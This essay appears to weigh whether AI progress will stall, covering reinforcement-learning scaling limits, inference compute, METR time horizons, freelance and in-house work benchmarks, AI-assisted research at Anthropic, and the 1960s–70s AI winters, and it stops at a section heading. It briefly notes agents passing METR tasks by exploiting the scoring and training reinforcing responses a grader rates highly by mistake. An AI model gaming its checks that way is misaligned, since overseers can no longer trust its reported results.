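Developers can use a language model as a substitute for an answer key. In HealthBench, a medical test, physicians write criteria for each conversation and a language model scores the response against them. A developer could use these scores as a reward, but training would then reinforce whatever the scoring model rates highly, including responses it rates highly by mistake. Because physicians have to write the criteria, this check also costs far more than an answer key for arithmetic.

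GLM-5.3's results suggest that some of the gains carry over. On GDPval-AA v2, a test built around professional work, its score rose from 1,508 to 1,769, slightly above the score Z.ai reports for Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, it rose only from 54.7 to 62.5, even with tools. According to Interconnects, the model is probably narrower than its leading American rivals, and many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Interconnects adds that every developer is having problems scaling reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have mixed reputations despite very high scores. Benchmark gains from this training probably overstate the gains in ordinary use.

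However, the supply of checkable work is growing because companies pay for it. Interconnects reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese developers, and may be selling them the same environments that leading American companies train on. Agents may also be able to learn from their attempts without a reward. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* describes agents trained on their own written explanations of their attempts. For example, an agent whose client rejected a proposal could learn from its account of the conversation that it had kept defending the proposal when the client was questioning the premise.

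### New abilities or sharper ones?

Reinforcement learning may only bring out what a base model can already do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions trained with it. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given enough attempts.

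A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, because it discards an unusual approach needed to solve the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 2%. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model has a 98% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only the first.

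If reinforcement learning only ever sharpens abilities the base model already has, the argument for an AI winter is considerably stronger. Pretraining would limit what models could do, and developers would run out of gains once they had sharpened all of those abilities.

Sharpening is still very useful in practice. A 2% chance of success is of little use to someone who needs one right answer and can't check 200 candidates. The comparison can also overstate the base model's ability, because some of its correct final answers may come from guesses or faulty reasoning, and 200 attempts give it many chances to get lucky.

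Long tasks weaken the objection further. Suppose a task takes 50 steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of finishing is about one in 10¹⁵, so no practical number of attempts would succeed. If training raises the chance to 98% per step, the model finishes 36% of the time. Training can therefore make a task feasible even when the base model could already do each step. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accordingly counts many of METR's tasks as ones that reinforcement learning made possible and that models could not have completed before with any amount of inference compute.

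Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, offers a theoretical account of how training and repeated attempts interact. In a simplified linear model, the failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to

k^(−β)

and more training raises β until it reaches a limit that depends on how unpredictable the hardest cases are. Raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 would mean that 100 attempts cut failures to 10% of their original level instead of 32%. Training therefore makes later attempts more valuable, at least for a while. Levi's model involves ordinary training on examples, so it can't settle what reinforcement learning does to a language model, but it gives a reason to expect both a period of rising returns and an end to it.

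### A million times the compute

The best-known calculation of the limits is in *How well does RL scale*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025). It starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. One half of the chart shows the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising with reinforcement learning compute, and the other half shows it rising with inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each axis covers about a hundredfold increase in compute.

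Using 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is roughly half as large, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 roughly agrees, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. As a rule of thumb, matching the gain from an x-fold increase in inference compute takes an x²-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

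Ord cites two estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Matching an inference increase with reinforcement learning takes the square of that increase in training compute, so a gain the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

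Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from almost none. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows how each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
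| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate o1 and o3. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third. From there, a tenfold increase adds almost its full cost to the total. Another millionfold increase for Grok 4 would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025, Ord thought that one more cheap tenfold increase might follow GPT-5, and that cheap scaling would then end.

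The calculation rests on little data. Epoch AI points out that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and that better algorithms can change the slopes. In one small-scale study, a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling Ord's slope would halve the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for a GPT-sized gain, so the gain would take 1,000 times the compute instead of a million times.

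Ord also attributes the poor returns to how little information a reward carries. A 10,000-token attempt might produce a single right-or-wrong signal, whereas pretraining on 10,000 tokens gives feedback on every one. A commenter under the post replied that a constant disadvantage would shift the whole curve without flattening it. The slope would be lower only if the disadvantage grew during training. This objection doesn't affect the slopes Ord measured, but it leaves them without a good explanation.

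### A one-time catch-up?

A related argument is that progress did speed up, but only temporarily. For about two years, developers could multiply reinforcement learning compute by moving chips from other uses. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total compute, its share of chips can no longer rise much, so it can grow only as fast as the total. Ord estimates that o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which OpenAI released about four months earlier. If the compute for a training run grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI estimates grows 3.3-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take almost two years.

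On this view, progress would slow to roughly its earlier rate but not stall, and the lead gained during the burst would be permanent. Epoch's data up to April 2026 cannot rule this out, because a two-year catch-up would look much like a permanently steeper trend.

Later progress does not fit a simple version of the argument. GLM-5.3 improved sharply in August 2026, ten months after Ord's forecast, with no change to its base model. Anthropic disclosed a figure of less than 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 models. If that includes post-training, better methods must account for much of those models' improvement. Neither case refutes Ord's rule, which concerns gains from compute alone. Ord told a commenter that the post's main claim was that growing compute would help progress less than before, and that its line about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence was stronger than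 intended.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

If Ord is right, the main way left to turn more compute into better results is to let models work longer on each problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave models budgets far larger than testers normally allow, replaced old parts of long attempts with summaries, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, took the five tests in this table. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the tests easier to compare.

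| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
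| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Individual models differ greatly from these averages, especially on the mathematics and expert questions, and the TerminalBench rate comes from a small increase in budget. Still, the rates vary widely between benchmarks. All six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, while all six were still improving on TerminalBench at the maximum. All ten models tested on a separate set of hacking tasks were also still improving at the maximum, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens.

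The point where the curve flattens also depends on the model's generation. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues analysed six tests task by task. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. Training thus raised the level that extra reasoning could reach, as one of Ord's critics had argued in the comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any given amount of inference compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

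Longer work helps most when the model gets feedback on whether it is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to users, because a problem counted as solved if any submission was right, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which submission that is.

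### Who pays for the extra reasoning?

A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Ord notes that many people pay about $1 a day for AI. At a constant price per token, a thousandfold increase in inference would cost each of them $1,000 a day, and Ord doubts that most would pay more than $10.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt replies that a rising bill can simply mean larger tasks. Suppose a programmer earns $100 an hour. If an older model does a one-hour task for $10 and a newer one does an eight-hour task for $80, the cost has risen eightfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as the programmer. If the newer model instead needed, say, $600 for the eight-hour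 task, the gain would come from unsustainable spending, because another such increase would make the model more expensive than the programmer. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Greenblatt's charts use invented data, so the post's argument is an informed judgement, not a measurement. One commenter suggested comparing how fast inference costs and task lengths double. Ord proposes the same comparison and explains that if both triple in a year, AI stays at the same fraction of human cost, but if inference costs grow faster, the best agents become less competitive with people.

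The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls over time. Epoch AI calculates that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. From the evidence it has seen, Epoch estimates that costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

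Ord assumes a slower fall, by a factor of about three a year. If a gain needs 1,000 times the inference compute, the cost would take about six years to return to its starting point at Ord's rate, compared with three to a little over four years at Epoch's. Epoch's range is not much longer than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

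## How close are current systems to human-level agency?

By late 2026 the best AI agents fell short of human-level agency, but they could often finish a self-contained software task that takes a specialist about a working week. They also completed a growing share of freelance projects to a professional standard. They did poorly on work that needs judgement, and they failed too often to work unsupervised for long.

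### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress towards human-level agency is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It measures a model's ability in human working time. Most benchmarks instead report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is hard to relate to people's work.

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

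An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, more than a hundred in all, six times each. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability p that the agent completes a task that takes a human t hours:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h / 4^(1/β), the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

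A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

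### Faster growth, wider error bars

METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024, and later data support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. Faisal's article also claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

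METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data cannot rule out a stall in a few years.

The newest values are also the least certain. Lee reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

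The interval is so wide because the model completed almost all of the tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks near it, including some that the model fails. Without them, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one more success or failure can move it by many hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The choice of statistical method also matters more for long time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but changed those of earlier models less.

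The shortage of long tasks was not new. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the leading models reached in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter accepted both criticisms but still found it hard to dispute that progress was exponential. That seems right, because time horizons have grown from seconds to days since 2020, and a threefold error in one model's horizon would barely change the trend.

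METR has also improved the measurements. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer. The week-long figures therefore probably depend partly on estimates of human time, since timing people on such long tasks is slow and expensive.

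### How reliable is a model with a 16-hour horizon?

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, and some commentators concluded that the model had broken the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a success rate of 50%, and that requiring 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks. He added that the tasks cover only software development, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks.

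A model's time horizons at the two published success rates can differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. Each model's two published points determine its curve, so the formula above also gives rough estimates of its horizons at higher success rates.

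| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (METR) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 16 hours |
| 80% (METR) | 27 minutes | 4 hours |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 2 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 7 seconds | 10 minutes |

METR does not estimate a 99% horizon because the estimate would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort it. The extrapolated rows still support Marcus's main point. A model that completes half of two-day tasks may be dependable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

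Reliability also seems to be improving. Between these two models, the 50% horizon grew about threefold while the 80% horizon grew ninefold, although METR measured the models on different versions of its task set. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the ones it publishes.

### Clean tasks and real jobs

Some critics think even a precise time horizon would be weak evidence of how well a system can do real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks differ from real jobs in ways its own researchers list. Software can score every task, which excludes most work that calls for value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone, rarely has to make a limited budget last, and is seldom penalized for a mistake. Witkin also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative.

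METR concedes much of this. It says agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, which used a well-known set of programming problems, the maintainers of the software projects would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed the tests. At that rate, a model whose code passes the tests 80% of the time does acceptable work about 40% of the time.

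METR's experiments with programmers also found much smaller effects than the time horizons might suggest. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Neither reduction is clearly different from zero. METR thinks late-2025 AI probably sped developers up, and that the gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

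But Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels. The chart is a poor guide to how many hours of somebody's job an agent can take over, but it is useful evidence that agents are improving quickly.

### Projects that somebody paid for

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale Labs from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, 358 verified freelancers supplied the projects, which were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects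 on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the leader in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, on work that no program can grade automatically.

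Some of the rise comes from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The Center for AI Safety paired the mid-2026 models it tested with stronger scaffolding than before, so the scores do not measure the models' improvement alone. Customers would not care whether the model or the scaffolding improved, since they buy the finished project.

A score of 41.3% also means that evaluators judged the agent's work worse than the professional's on nearly six projects in ten, and a client would have to find out which ones. Each project is a single commission with a defined end, so the index does not test whether an agent can keep working for a client over a year.

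Work inside an organisation seems to be harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. One plausible reason is that models lack context. Like a freelancer, a model starts out knowing little about the organisation, while an employee knows what colleagues have recently tried and what the organisation considers good work.

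### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing monthly figures on how often its models succeeded at staff members' real tasks of different lengths. Google released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI updated its own figures in November. The technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that charts such as METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do.

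Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, finds that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also estimated these 80% time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Those estimates were about six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure. Naam also found that OpenAI's real task lengths grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

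Part of the gap comes from how METR counts time. Its human testers are skilled but new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If staff at OpenAI and Google are that much faster than METR's testers, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. At the recent pace of doubling, that is six to eight months of progress.

The 80% success rate is also a fragile place to make the comparison. Real assignments can fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request or a broken tool. Suppose that a share f of all assignments fails this way, and that a model otherwise follows Mythos Preview's curve, where β is about 1 and h is 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is then

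16 × ((1 − f) / 0.8 − 1) hours

If no assignments fail because of bad specifications or faulty tools (f = 0), the 80% horizon is four hours. It falls to two hours if 10% of assignments fail this way, one hour if 15% do, and 12 minutes if 19% do. At 19%, the 50% horizon would fall much less, from 16 hours to about 10. A model that performs exactly as METR measured could therefore produce figures like Naam's if nearly a fifth of its assignments had these problems.

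Naam got the 16-minute figure by correcting OpenAI's figure for such failures, and reports that the uncertainty in this correction doesn't change the conclusions much. But an error of a few percentage points in the correction could change the answer severalfold. A comparison at 50% would be a more robust test.

The slow growth is even weaker evidence. METR's trend of a doubling every 3.6 months implies a little over a twofold rise between June and October, and changes in how staff use the models could easily hide a rise of that size. As models improve, people give them harder tasks with shorter instructions, so the success rate at a given task length can stay flat while ability rises. OpenAI also changed its method between its two reports. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses a fixed set of projects, the best score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% over roughly the same months.

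Naam's figures are better evidence of how much a manager can delegate today. A good employee asks what a vague request means, so failures caused by vague requests still count against an agent meant to replace that employee. Judging by these figures, agents can do only short pieces of ordinary work without close checking, even in companies whose staff know the models best.

### AI research at Anthropic

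Agents have changed work most at AI companies. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff got an unusually close look at one of them, Anthropic, to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

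The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

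The speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would also explain the lower figure. According to Mowshowitz, the data from released models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but the data are not consistent with this once Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

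The phrase "1.9 times as fast" is also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures ability in equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. If a point near the top of the index represents less ability than a point near the bottom, a steeper line need not mean faster progress. The rough link between index points and time horizons helps, because a steeper line then at least means that the length of tasks models can finish doubles sooner.

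METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Anthropic is progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, and if the causes are additive, the rate would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can hold if the extra money went on things other than training runs. Outsiders cannot settle what caused the acceleration while most of the evidence is secret.

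Employees give much larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's earlier experiments found that developers judge their own speed-ups badly.

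Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55% of the research 12 times as fast and the other 45% takes as long as before, the whole takes about half the time. If AI did that 55% instantly, the research would still be only about 2.2 times as fast overall. Going much faster would require AI to take over more of the remaining work.

According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, and staff described its role mainly as assistance. However, METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

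Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the secrecy makes METR's work harder to check. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

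The investigation is the best evidence against an imminent stall, because AI that speeds up research can offset diminishing returns. However, the evidence covers only one company and only abilities that benchmarks can measure.

### What is still missing

Reliability matters because an agent's failures take up people's time. Suppose a task would take an engineer eight hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes two. If the agent succeeds half the time and the engineer redoes the failures from scratch, the task takes the engineer six hours on average. At 80% success it takes 3.6 hours. But if checking takes five hours, as it might with a long piece of unfamiliar code, an agent that succeeds half the time raises the average to nine hours, which is longer than the engineer would take alone. An agent that people could trust without checking would save all eight hours, so going from 80% to 99%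 success may matter more than a longer horizon.

In METR's November update, the clearest gap between models and people was in judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its own work, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that choosing a research direction is a similar problem, because nobody can quickly check the choice and reward it in training. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been critical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

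Models have advanced much further on problems whose answers can be checked. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a mathematics problem in 2026 that had been open for 87 years. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 almost artificial general intelligence, or a "jagged" form of it. Models can also improve in areas where they are weak. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 controls robots better than earlier models, even on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and that it beat most purpose-built systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. LeCun's objection that language models cope badly with physical detail is weaker than it was a year earlier.

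Learning on the job may be the hardest gap to close. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or a freelancer with no background could do in two hours. If an experienced insider is up to ten times faster, an agent that can match a newcomer's week of work may match only half a day of the insider's. A human newcomer closes much of that gap over the following months. An agent with fixed parameters can close it only as far as its notes and context allow, and a later version of the model may also know nothing about that workplace.

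METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index can't show whether an agent learns on the job, because the agent starts each task afresh. Showing that would require giving one agent the same job for six months and comparing its work in the last month with its work in the first.

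## What caused the earlier AI winters?

Today's agents do better in tests than in ordinary work, and earlier AI systems had the same weakness more severely. Funders paid for systems that had done well in small demonstrations, then withdrew when they failed at anything larger. Each withdrawal involved a technical limit, a broken promise and a funder with its own reasons for leaving.

### Machine translation

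Machine translation lost its funding first. In January 1954 a program from Georgetown University and IBM turned simple Russian sentences into readable English, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." Over the next decade the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA spent about $20 million on the field. The agencies wanted software that could translate Russian scientific papers into English as readable as an American scientist's.

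In 1964 these agencies paid for an expert committee, known as ALPAC and chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to review the work. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reprints four programs' translations of the same article on space biology. In one of them, guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". Others printed two possible meanings of a Russian word, as in "onion/bow". In tests on physics texts, readers of the raw output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The sentences from 1954 were easier to read than this later output because they were simple or specially selected, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

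The technical limit was that a program with a dictionary and grammar rules could not determine that a word meaning either "onion" or "bow" was more likely to mean "onion" in an article about seeds. The MIT researcher Victor Yngve called this a semantic barrier and thought adequate translation would require a machine that understood the text.

Machine translation could also have saved little money. The Air Force's machine translations, which people had to correct, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators. A government service using freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words. It had 4,000 translators under contract and needed about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on all translation, so even a perfect machine could not have saved more than that.

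After the ALPAC report, funders withdrew. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions still had machine translation projects, and according to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the NSF gave the subject no further attention until 1985. Hutchins (1996) thinks people exaggerate the report's effect, since some projects continued. The Air Force, the largest funder, had already cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962 and 1963, before a brief jump in 1964. ALPAC wanted research on language to continue. Pierce recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for it, after others worried that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop everything.

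### Perceptrons

AI's founders had promised much more than translation. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years, machines would be able to replace people in every job in an organisation. Simon and most other leading researchers favoured symbolic AI, which relies on rules that people write.

The main rival was the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed with money from the US Navy. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that it cannot compute some very basic functions. One is "exclusive or", which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The proof takes a few lines:

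- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t is at least 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so the first weight is greater than t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so the second weight is greater than t.
- The two weights together are then greater than 2t, and so greater than t. Inputs 1 and 1 therefore give 1, when they should give 0.

According to Senator, researchers largely abandoned perceptrons after this. The proof covers only networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the problem, but methods for training such networks became widely known only in the 1980s. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed the whole approach in two sentences.

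### The Lighthill report

In Britain the decision lay mainly with the Science Research Council, which funded most university science. AI researchers were sending it more and more applications, and Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of the field. He spent 39 days on his survey. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) included it along with replies from other scientists.

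Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of building robots. He found respectable progress in the first two and very little in the third. He thought the disappointments came mainly from researchers overlooking the "combinatorial explosion". If a program can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans. A computer a million times faster could search only six steps further in the same time.

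The programs that worked avoided this search by relying on human knowledge. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which used detailed rules from chemistry to work out the structure of compounds. It was useful, but its reliance on those rules undermined the hope of a general method. AI also faced strong competition from conventional engineering. An automatic landing system for aircraft, built without AI, had just met a safety standard of less than one failure in ten million.

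Optimistic predictions made the disappointment worse. As late as 1972, respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that taking Lighthill's three categories seriously would lose most AI researchers at once. But British funders lost confidence in the field for almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new money through the Alvey Programme.

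### Cuts in the United States

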